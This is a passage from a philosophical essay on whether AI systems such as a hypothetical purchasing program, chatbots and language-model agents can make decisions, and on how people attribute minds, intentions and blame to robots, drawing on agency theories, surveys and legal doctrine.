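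Something similar could happen in a machine. Suppose the purchasing program aims to keep the production line running and registers that dropping the supplier would help. It checks the supplier's history so often that the server runs out of memory and restarts with its factory settings, which cancel every contract under review. The program's goal and information caused the cancellation, but the program did not decide to cancel the contract.

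The two counterfactuals in List's account of free will do not rule out this case. The program would not have overloaded the server without the goal, so the contract would have survived. With the goal, it would also have overloaded the server an hour later.

One proposed remedy requires the intention to cause the action directly, with nothing like a restart in between. Another requires the behaviour to be sensitive to new information. If the supplier had offered a free reserve of parts, a program weighing its options might have kept the contract, but the restart would have ended it anyway. Harry Frankfurt looks at whether the agent guides the movement as it happens. *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* (Di Nucci, 2013) argues that philosophers should stop trying to rescue causal theories and build on Frankfurt's idea of guidance instead. For cases like the wild pigs, Alfred Mele and Paul Moser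 require the result to come about roughly as the agent planned.

Philosophers have not agreed on a solution. For machines, sensitivity is the most practical test, because engineers can change the information halfway through and see whether the outcome changes.

### Settling the question

Deciding is itself an action, which creates a puzzle for the standard theory. If every action needs an intention behind it, a manager who decides to drop a supplier would seem to need a prior intention to decide exactly that, but then she would already have made up her mind. Mele answers that she needs only an intention to settle what to do about the supplier. She then decides on purpose, without having intended beforehand to decide to drop the supplier.

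Michael Bratman explains what settling involves. Suppose you can take one holiday this year and find Poughkeepsie and Daytona Beach equally attractive. Wanting to go to both leaves the matter open. Once you intend to go to Daytona Beach, you can book a hotel and plan what to do there. An intention therefore ends deliberation that could have gone on indefinitely, and it gives you and other people something to plan around. It must be fairly stable to do either, because there would be no point in booking the hotel if you expected to change your mind tomorrow.

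One version of the purchasing program recalculates the supplier's score every minute and displays "cancel" whenever the score is too low. It might display "cancel" at 9:00 and "keep" at 9:01, so nobody could sensibly order from a replacement. A second version settles the question, places an order elsewhere, moves the delivery slots and reopens the question only if something important changes. The second version's output works as a decision does on Bratman's account, while the first's is more like a gauge reading.

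Some decisions commit a person only briefly. A diner who picks the soup has decided, but she needs no plan beyond eating it. Sergio Tenenbaum doubts that planning requires a special mental state, because he thinks the same rational requirements apply to sticking to a plan as to carrying through any action that takes time. If he is right, engineers can check whether the program carries its course of action through, without looking for a component that stores "intentions".

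### Agency without beliefs or plans

In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde explain why a bacterium that swims towards food counts as an agent. They set three conditions. An agent must mark itself off from its surroundings, be the active source of what it does, and regulate its activity by a norm of its own. A kitten being warmed by its mother fails the second condition, because the mother does the warming. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease fail the third, because they serve no norm. The bacterium meets all three. It constantly rebuilds itself, and it keeps itself going by finding food.

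Ordinary robots do not meet Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions for agency, because the robots' designers determine what counts as the robot and what counts as success. If the purchasing program cancels the wrong contract, this harms the factory, but the program does not start to break down. Barandiaran and colleagues do not think agents have to be alive, though. A program that had to earn the money for its own servers would come somewhat closer to meeting their conditions. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025), self-maintenance remains the basis of agency, from the first protocells to human autonomy.

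Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, looks at how a system learned to do what it does. He begins with Dretske's theory that a system acts if it has learned to respond to an internal state because that state is correlated with something in its environment. A bird that has learned to eat red pellets qualifies, but a thermostat does not, because its makers built in the response. AlexNet, a 2012 program that learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories, also qualifies, although it pursues no goal. Its developers showed it the correct label for each picture, and its answers had no effect on which picture came next.

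In reinforcement learning, a system receives a numerical reward after each output, and its outputs affect what situation it faces next. It learns the long-term value of each action by correcting its estimates. In one common method, the correction is based on this quantity:

reward + discount × value of the best next action − old estimate

Suppose the purchasing program pays a second supplier to hold parts in reserve. The payment earns a reward of −1 but leads to a situation where the best next action has an estimated value of 10. If the old estimate for paying was 0 and the discount for later rewards is 0.9, the result is −1 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 8. The program raises its estimate by some fraction of 8, so it becomes more likely to pay for a reserve despite the immediate loss. Butlin calls such behaviour instrumental and argues that the capacity for it makes a system an agent in a minimal sense.

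By this standard, whether a chatbot is an agent depends on its training. Learning to predict text resembles AlexNet's training. But if developers then reward whole answers, that may be just enough for minimal agency, because each word the chatbot writes becomes part of its next input, so it can learn to begin an answer in a way that helps it later in the same answer.

Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, adds that systems that search ahead using a model of their environment can reasonably be said to act for reasons. According to *Agency as a functional kind* (2026), the essence of agency in both animals and machines is a similar ability to model what would happen if they acted in different ways.

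Agency could also come in degrees. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, distinguishes five dimensions:

- goal-directedness, which the other four presuppose
- autonomy, or starting one's own activity and learning from experience
- efficacy, or affecting the world without someone else's help
- planning
- intentionality, or acting for reasons

One system has more agency overall than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. A chatbot without tools scores low on efficacy because it only produces text for people to act on. But not every dimension matters for deciding. Dung accepts that a person with locked-in syndrome who can move only her eyes has little efficacy. Such a person can still decide to refuse a treatment.

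Luciano Floridi (2023) requires the least of an agent. He describes language models as agents without intelligence because they can act successfully without understanding anything. Maud van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, objects that a chatbot doesn't produce meaningful text by itself. Someone has to write a suitable prompt and correct the result, so the real agent is the partnership between the chatbot and that person, who is intelligent. This account fits the chatbots of 2023 well, but it is less convincing when a program works through a long task and its user sees only the outcome.

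Van Lier also argues that Floridi's notion of an agent is too broad. In an earlier paper, Floridi and J. W. Sanders count anything that initiates a change in its environment as an agent, and they accept that this makes a person no different from an earthquake. Van Lier would reserve the word for systems that things can be "up to", an idea from the philosopher Helen Steward. Such agents follow stable patterns but can depart from them. It is unclear whether self-driving laboratories, which generate hypotheses and run experiments to test them, are agents in this sense or just highly automated. The objection to Floridi succeeds at least for decisions. An earthquake changes its surroundings without deciding anything, so a system can be an agent in Floridi's sense without making decisions.

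### Goals that come from someone else

The staff gave the purchasing program the goal of keeping the line running, so a critic might say that it only carried out their decision. According to *Rethinking personhood and agency* (Gao and Nkoulou Mvondo, 2026), the philosopher Swanepoel denies that current AI systems are agents or persons, partly because they are programmed. Gao and Nkoulou Mvondo reply that biology, society and the environment "program" human beings too.

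The reply shows that an agent can make decisions while pursuing a goal that someone else set. A newly hired buyer doesn't decide that the line should keep running, because her employer gives her that goal, but she does decide which supplier to drop. Chai and Railton (2025) describe most AI agents similarly in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper they updated in July 2026. A passenger gives a driverless taxi its destination, and the taxi forms sub-goals and plans for getting there. So the program could have decided how to protect the line even if it didn't decide that the line should be protected.

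The program still differs from the buyer, who accepted her employer's goal and can resign. If deciding on a means requires having accepted the end, the program as described has not decided anything. But this requirement seems too strict, because a conscript who never accepted the aims of a war still decides which path to take through a wood.

Barandiaran and colleagues reject goals from outside for a different reason. They argue that nothing is at stake for a system whose norms exist only for its designers. This plausibly explains why food matters to a bacterium, but it fits many human decisions less well, since a buyer choosing between two good suppliers may have nothing at stake herself. Barandiaran and colleagues could reply that she has taken on her firm's norms and that failing to meet them affects her social identity. They would then have to explain why a program could not take on norms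 in the same way.

Dung holds that agency can come from evolution, design or something else, but that a system is more autonomous the more it relies on learning. A cat, for example, acquires new preferences that nobody gave it. The purchasing program would be more autonomous in this sense if it learned from experience to prefer nearby suppliers than if a programmer had written in that preference.

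### Waiting for a prompt

Many chatbots do nothing until someone sends them a message. Dung concludes that ChatGPT lacks even minimal autonomy, and van Lier asks whether a language model can settle anything unprompted or choose not to respond.

People also make many decisions only when someone asks them to. A judge rules on the cases that others bring, and she usually has to give some ruling. List's point that a system needs to meet his conditions only while it is choosing applies here too. An engineer could also easily avoid the objection by setting a timer to start the purchasing program every morning, but that would hardly turn its outputs into decisions if they were not decisions before.

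How much the prompt leaves open matters more. Chai and Railton say that early versions of ChatGPT only reacted to prompts, whose content controlled the responses. They contrast these with an agent asked to buy a cinema ticket, which might check schedules, read reviews and consider what the user has liked before, without further prompting. The request starts this process but doesn't determine which film the agent picks.

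The objection identifies a real weakness of a chatbot that answers one question and stops. It may recommend dropping the supplier, but it will not stay to arrange a replacement, and if someone asks again tomorrow it may recommend the opposite. It lacks the stability that Bratman describes, and memory would do more to provide that than the ability to start without a prompt.

### Whether someone has to be conscious

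Davidson does not mention experience in his theory. Its defenders point out that people can act for reasons without consciously considering them, as when a driver changes gear while talking. Dung also leaves consciousness out of his definition of acting for reasons. He proposes that it is enough to have beliefs and be able to reflect on one's reasons and endorse or revise them.

Searle's connection principle implies that a system that could never be conscious has no beliefs or intentions, and therefore makes no decisions. Philosophers who ground all mental content in experience are committed to a similar conclusion. Nahmias and colleagues require consciousness for free choices, since they think a free agent must care about things. Someone could accept this and still hold that an unfeeling machine makes decisions, though not free ones.

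When a person reaches for a cup, her brain's motor system calculates how to move each finger, but she does not decide on those movements. Perhaps this is because she is not aware of the calculations, which is one argument for requiring decisions to be conscious. However, she also cannot reflect on the calculations or change them in light of her other goals. The example shows that a decision must belong to the whole agent, but it does not show whether this depends on consciousness or on the ability to reflect.

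Dung's case for leaving consciousness out of an account of agency is largely practical. Consciousness is hard to detect, so if agency depended on it, researchers could rarely tell which systems were agents. That is a good reason to study the two separately, but it is not evidence that a system could have the highest degree of agency without any experience, which Dung regards as an open question.

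More plausibly, the program needs only something close to access consciousness of the late deliveries to drop the supplier because of them. Chai and Railton see little reason to think existing AI agents have phenomenal consciousness, but they find access consciousness less contentious and suggest that a system's model of itself could be the beginning of access consciousness.

### Six systems compared

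The table gives rough ratings for typical examples of six systems. A question mark means that philosophers or researchers dispute the rating.

| System | Goal-directedness | Content | Understanding | Commitment to plans | Consciousness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Low (?) | Low (?) | None | None | None |
| Chess computer | Medium (?) | Medium (?) | Low (?) | None | None |
| Chatbot answering one question | Low (?) | Medium (?) | Medium (?) | None | Probably none (?) |
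| Language-model agent with memory and tools | High (?) | Medium (?) | Medium (?) | Medium (?) | Probably none (?) |
| Corporation | High (?) | High (?) | Medium (?) | High | Probably none (?) |
| Adult human | High | High | High | High | High |

A chess computer looks many moves ahead but normally chooses afresh each turn, so its earlier calculations do not commit it to anything. An agent with memory can write down a plan and follow it for many steps. Whether this is commitment depends on whether the agent sticks to the plan despite distractions and revises it when the facts change.

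The corporation's ratings are disputed because its goals and knowledge might really belong to its members. Chai and Railton argue that a corporation is an agent in its own right. It can outlive all its members and stay politically neutral even when they all have political views. Courts can also fine it or break it up without supposing that it has a unified mind.

The second table shows what each account requires. The accounts of Barandiaran and colleagues, Butlin, and Floridi are about minimal agency, so their rows apply to decisions only if any choice a minimal agent makes counts as a decision.

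| Account | Goal-directedness | Content | Understanding | Commitment to plans | Consciousness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Yes | Yes | Seeing how the act serves the goal | No | No |
| Davidson with Searle's principle | Yes | Yes | Seeing how the act serves the goal | No | At least potentially |
| Anscombe | Yes | Yes | Knowing what one is doing | No | Unclear |
| Bratman | Yes | Yes | Fitting means to ends | Yes | No |
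| Dung, for acting for reasons | Yes | Yes | Reflecting on reasons | No | No |
| Butlin, for minimal agency | Yes, through learning | In a thin sense | No | No | No |
| Barandiaran and colleagues | Yes, with norms of its own | No | No | No | No |
| Floridi | No | No | No | No | No |

The thermostat qualifies only on Floridi's account. A chess computer that taught itself by playing qualifies on both Floridi's and Butlin's, but one that follows hand-written rules doesn't qualify on Butlin's. The single-question chatbot might satisfy Davidson if its states have content, but it doesn't make the kind of lasting plan that interests Bratman. An adult human qualifies on every account.

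The purchasing program most resembles the language-model agent. Suppose it drops the supplier because of the late deliveries, orders from a replacement and keeps that arrangement until it gets new information. Someone who accepts Bratman's view of planning, and Coelho Mollo and Millière's view of content, should then say that the program decided. Searle would say that only the people at the factory can decide anything, and Barandiaran and colleagues would ask what the program stood to lose.

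## Whether people mean what they say about machine minds

The staff who say the purchasing program "decided" may not be taking sides in this dispute. People say their car "refuses" to start even though they don't think it has a will. If the staff are speaking the same way, a researcher who counts them as believers in machine agency has misunderstood them.

### Saying, believing and accepting

In *Folk-Ontological Stances Towards Robots and Psychological Human Likeness*, Datteri (2025) imagines a man who watches a small robot called NAO and says, "NAO believes that this is an apple." The man could hold any of several views about whether the robot's mental states exist. Datteri calls ordinary people's views on this question folk-ontological stances.

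| Stance | What the man believes | Why he might still say it |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | NAO has this belief | He means it literally |
| Eliminativism, or anti-realism | NAO has no such belief | He wants to give a bystander that impression |
| Reductionism | NAO is in some non-mental state that makes the sentence reasonable | Its object detector has produced "apple" and not "banana" |
| Fictionalism | NAO has this belief in a story | He and a child are pretending that NAO is their friend |
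| Agnosticism | Nothing either way | It helps him to predict what NAO will do |

The agnostic's reason in the last row involves accepting a claim without believing it. Someone proving a theorem may accept a premise just to see what follows. The two attitudes can conflict. A man who hallucinates a dog in his living room may still believe it is there, yet accept his doctor's word that it is not and go to hospital. He can choose what to accept but not what to believe. Similarly, a buyer could accept that the purchasing program wants to keep the line running, because this helps her predict its orders, and have no view about whether it wants anything.

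Datteri argues that attributing a mental state to a robot means believing that the robot has it, so this buyer attributes nothing. Other robotics researchers, including Sam Thellman and Tom Ziemke, have written that people can attribute mental states without committing to the states being real. Datteri replies that people can say things non-literally but cannot believe them non-literally. The disagreement is partly about how to use the word "attribute", but it also matters in practice because researchers usually collect statements and questionnaire answers, then report them as if they were beliefs.

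Thellman and Ziemke also point out that there is no evidence that such beliefs affect how well people predict a robot's behavior. Two buyers might predict the same cancellation even if only one of them thinks the program really has a goal. They might still disagree about whether deleting the program would be wrong.

### A first survey of stances

In *Realist, Anti-realist, or Agnostic?*, Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues (2026) report a pilot study with 66 Swedish-speaking adults. Participants chose which of three statements best matched their view of today's robots, then did the same for robots in principle, including future ones.

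| View | Today's robots | Robots in principle |
|---|---|---|
| They have, or can have, thoughts and intentions | 5% | 18% |
| Don't know | 24% | 30% |
| They lack genuine thoughts and intentions, or cannot have any | 71% | 52% |

Participants who denied that robots think mostly explained that robots are programmed, or that they lack biology or consciousness. The few who said robots do think said the answer depends on how one defines thinking. A yes-or-no question would have forced about a quarter of the participants to give an opinion on today's robots that they did not hold.

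Participants then rated 15 statements meant to make them reflect, such as "Bacteria can think", and answered the question about robots in principle again. Sixty of the 66 kept their answer. Thellman and colleagues suggest that the answers may therefore express beliefs, since people revise what they merely accept more readily than what they believe. This is weak evidence, because the statements gave participants no new information about robots, and people who answer the same question twice in one sitting have a reason to be consistent. The researchers describe the reflection phase as short and generic.

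The researchers used a small convenience sample. Even if the sample had been random, the 71 percent would be compatible with a true figure of about 59 to 81 percent. The wording was also uneven, since the statement denying thoughts to today's robots contained the word "genuine" and the statement about robots in principle did not. Someone who thinks robots have intentions in a thin sense could still agree that they lack "genuine" ones, so part of the difference between the columns may come from that word. The three options also do not separate reductionists from fictionalists, so they reveal little about why someone who denies that robots think might still say that a robot decided something.

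### Robots as puppets

Clark and Fischer (2023), in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, propose that people treat social robots much as they treat puppets. They describe a robot called Smooth that offers water to three Danish adults and says "Cheers!" in English. One woman lifts her glass and answers "Cheers", then turns to her companions and speaks Danish, which would be rude in front of an English-speaking guest.

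On this theory, people can see a depiction in three ways. Michelangelo's *David* is a block of marble, a statue of a man, and David preparing to fight Goliath. A robot is likewise a machine, a prop and a character. The woman toasts the character while knowing that the machine has no arms to lift a glass. There is no contradiction in this, just as there is none when people chat with a ventriloquist's dummy while knowing who supplies the voice.

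The theory would also explain some odd survey answers. In one study, 90 children and teenagers spent 15 minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie. Sixty percent said that it had feelings, and 89 percent said that a person could sell it. Clark and Fischer suggest that the participants were thinking of the character when asked about feelings and of the machine when asked about selling it. But people believe that dogs have feelings and still sell them, so participants could have thought that Robovie had feelings and could be owned, without distinguishing a character from the machine.

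Malle and Zhao (2023), in *The now and future of social robots as depictions*, point out that the proposal conflates two claims, that robots are depictions and that people think of them as depictions, and only the second is about psychology. Other critics accept neither claim. Guido Orgs and Emily Cross argue that a robot that hands someone a drink is taking part in a real social interaction, and Ori Friedman and Arber Tasimi suggest that people may see robots as genuine agents with limited minds.

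In their reply to critics, *On depicting social agents*, Clark and Fischer (2023) argue that seeing a robot "as" a real agent implies that it is not one. That does not answer the psychological objection, because people could believe that a robot is an agent and be wrong. They have a better answer to critics who point out that robots arouse real emotions, which is that films do too. When researchers showed 150 students a clip in which a mother grieves for her daughter, about a fifth cried, though they all presumably knew that they were watching an actress.

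However, if tears, politeness and conversation are all compatible with pretence, as this answer implies, they are also poor evidence for it. Seeing where people stop playing along would be more informative. Audiences at *Hamlet*, for example, don't call an ambulance when Polonius is stabbed. Clark and Fischer expect that someone who saw a forklift truck injure a man would rush to help him, but would calmly contact the owner if it hit a robot. They are probably right, but someone who believed that the robot was a real agent incapable of pain might do the same.

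The theory also fits some people better than others. *Behaviourism's Revenge* (Shevlin, 2025) distinguishes ironic anthropomorphism, as when someone calls a car sulky, from the unironic kind, which people would endorse on reflection. Many users treat an AI companion as interactive fiction. But in 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine sought legal representation for a language model that he thought was showing signs of sentience, and he lost his job. He was probably sincere, since people do not usually risk their careers for a character they know to be fictional.

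### First reactions and second thoughts

*The roles of cognitive dissonance and normative reasoning in attributions of minds to robots* (Baker, Li and colleagues, 2024) reviews the common view that people automatically attribute human-like minds to machines, then withdraw some of the attribution when they reflect. If so, someone who says "It decided" might take it back after thinking about it. Evidence for this view includes findings that people apply social norms to computers after very little interaction and that even infants seem to attribute goals to ambiguous objects that move in certain ways.

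Other experiments suggest the opposite order. In one task, participants learned that a human, a robot or a computer had picked one of two objects on a table. Someone then swapped the objects' positions, and participants predicted what the agent would pick next. An agent that wanted that particular object should follow it to its new place. Participants predicted this much more for the human than for the machines, and giving the robot a human form did not change their predictions. They attributed more goal-directedness to the robot only after paying close attention to a series of its choices. In a related study, people who answered quickly distinguished more sharply between humans and machines than people who answered slowly.

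Baker and colleagues then asked online participants to watch a video of a robot whose intentions were ambiguous. Those who reported more mental conflict attributed more mind to it. This is only an association, and an earlier study with a very limited robot had found the opposite. The details of the encounter probably matter. People may think more of a robot that does better than expected and less of one that fails at something simple.

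Researchers cannot assume that people's quick answers attribute more of a mind to a machine, or that their slow answers show what they really believe. A manager might accept an engineer's assurance that the purchasing program wants nothing, yet still feel that it has a grudge against the supplier. Her considered denial would then resemble the hallucinating man's decision to go to hospital, and her feeling may be closer to what she believes.

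### Whether people blame machines in earnest

People can say casually that a program decided something, but blame is more serious because it can affect who apologises, who pays and who loses a job. If people blame a machine for what it knew and wanted, they seem to mean that it really did know and want something.

In 2021 Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer tested this with a story about a human, a group or a robot that knowingly risks causing serious harm. Participants attributed blame and guilty states of mind to all three to a similar degree. When given the option, they were mostly unwilling to say that the robot "knew" only in a metaphorical sense.

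This is some of the most direct evidence that people mean such statements literally, but a fictionalist could explain it. In the story, Sherlock Holmes knows literally, not just metaphorically, who committed the murder. Participants who read about an imaginary robot may have answered in the same way, without believing that any actual robot knows anything.

People may also blame a machine without thinking it has much of a mind. A meta-analysis of psychological experiments in Noh's *Folk Understanding of Artificial Moral Agency* (2025) found that people treat some existing AI systems as moral agents without thinking they are conscious or free. People also spread the responsibility among users, programmers and manufacturers, even when they think none of them did anything wrong. In three studies with 628 participants, Meier, Wylie and Laham's *Who's to Blame?* found that people blamed agents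 that violated a norm more than agents that followed it, and that this difference was no smaller for machines than for humans. Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?* describes a study of driving assistants in which it made no difference whether the assistant warned the driver in words or by vibrating the steering wheel, though participants are unlikely to have thought that the vibrating wheel intended any harm.

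A weaker sense of "responsible", in which a faulty brake is responsible for a crash, would explain these results. Clark and Fischer suggest another explanation, that people may see a robot tutor that makes mistakes as a representative of the school. In the same way, a bakery's customer may blame a rude server but hold the bakery legally responsible, because the server acts on its behalf. This explanation fits Noh's finding that people spread responsibility, and it applies whether people take the tutor for a real agent or for a character.

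Wording might affect how seriously people take a machine's part in an outcome. In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, Petersen and Almor (2025) told 122 students about "Dr. A.I.", a language model whose dangerous advice put several people in hospital. One version said Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" a cure, while the other described it as a tool that had generated the recommendation. Students then rated the responsibility of the AI, the company and the patients from 1 to 100.

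The AI's average rating was 50 in the first version and 49 in the second, so the wording made no overall difference. But in a statistical model that took experience into account, students with little experience of AI held it more responsible when the text described it as an agent (*p* = .032), while more experienced students did not. Petersen and Almor conclude that experience protects people from the influence of such language. That is plausible, since someone who doesn't know how a system works may rely on the text's description of it. But the versions differed in content as well as grammar, because only the first stated that there had been an error. Students' general tendency to anthropomorphise, measured by a questionnaire, did not predict how responsible they held the AI.

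How researchers ask about blame can matter as much as how they describe the machine. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* reports that people who saw more of a mind in an AI system blamed it more. They also tended to blame the company less when they had to divide the blame between the parties, but not when they rated each party separately. If staff had to split 100 points of blame between a purchasing program and the manager who installed it, the manager might seem to have escaped some blame only because any points given to the program could not go to the manager.

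### Intent in the law

Courts have to decide what counts as intentional without waiting for a theory of machine minds. Gervais and Nay argued in *The Phantom Agent* (2026) that courts can do this because the law uses intent to allocate responsibility, not to describe anyone's inner life. Their clearest example is a contract case, *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), in which a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm said he had been joking. The court enforced the agreement anyway, because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed that he meant it.

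American statutes also recognise contracts that "electronic agents" make even when no human reviews them, and the decision to deploy the system supplies the required intention. So if the purchasing program ordered parts from a new supplier overnight, the manufacturer could not escape the contract by saying that no employee knew about the order. Courts also convict corporations of crimes by treating an employee's state of mind as the company's own.

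Gervais and Nay argue that an AI system is not a legal person but that its conduct can sometimes count as intentional, with humans or companies bearing the responsibility. They report an experiment in which an AI agent had to set up a server while the researchers introduced one failure after another. In 50 trials, the agent often changed its methods and sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal. Courts treat this kind of persistence in humans as a sign of purpose.

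Their argument is stronger for contracts and corporations than for individual crimes. They emphasise that criminal courts infer intent from conduct, but something can be inferred and still be real, as fire is when people infer it from smoke. When a jury concludes from a man's repeated attempts to enter a house that he meant to break in, it is usually drawing a conclusion about his mind. He can try to show that the conclusion is mistaken, for example by proving that he thought the house was his own.

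Where their account does apply, it gives an example of acceptance without belief. A judge could treat the cancellation as intentional to decide who owes the supplier money, and have no opinion about whether the program had a mind. What lawyers say a machine intended is therefore little evidence of what they think happens inside it.

### What a rating measures

Suppose three participants each give a robot 4 out of 7 for having free will. One may believe it has limited free will, another may have no idea and choose the midpoint, and the third may be sure it has none but think "free" fairly describes how it behaves. The average rating does not distinguish these cases. An average can also describe very few of the participants. For example, the responsibility ratings for Dr. A.I. averaged 49 out of 100, but the most common answers were 0, 50 and 100.

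This ambiguity matters less in experiments with imaginary machines. Everyone knows that Sal, the robot in the coffee shop, does not exist, so questions about him are about what is true in the story, like the question of whether Hamlet was mad. When participants deny that the non-conscious Sal acted freely, we still learn something about what they think free will requires, but not whether they think any real machine is free.

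Studies of real systems are more vulnerable to the problem that people may not mean their answers literally. When Chen and colleagues' video about AI companions raised people's ratings of language models, some viewers may have changed their beliefs, while others only became more comfortable talking about the models that way. Waytz and colleagues told participants to answer literally, which should help. But Rueben (2023), in *Meta-cognition about social robots could be difficult*, warns that people may be unable to report accurately how they are thinking about a robot, which would include whether they are pretending.

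Correlations between ratings are even less trustworthy. Whatever they believe, participants who use mental words freely will tend to rate machines high on free will, emotion and consciousness, and those who use the words strictly literally will rate them low on all three. This problem least affects results in which one rating changes much more than another. For example, control by scientists lowered ratings of a machine's free will but hardly changed ratings of its consciousness. If participants had just become less willing to use mental words, both ratings should have fallen.

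Researchers could reduce the ambiguity by asking participants, after each rating, whether they believe the statement, find it a useful way to talk, think it true only in the story, or don't know. They could also attach a financial cost to the answer, for example by letting participants give up part of their study payment to stop someone from erasing the robot. People who are only playing along would have less reason to pay, although some might still pay out of attachment, as they might to save a favourite puppet.
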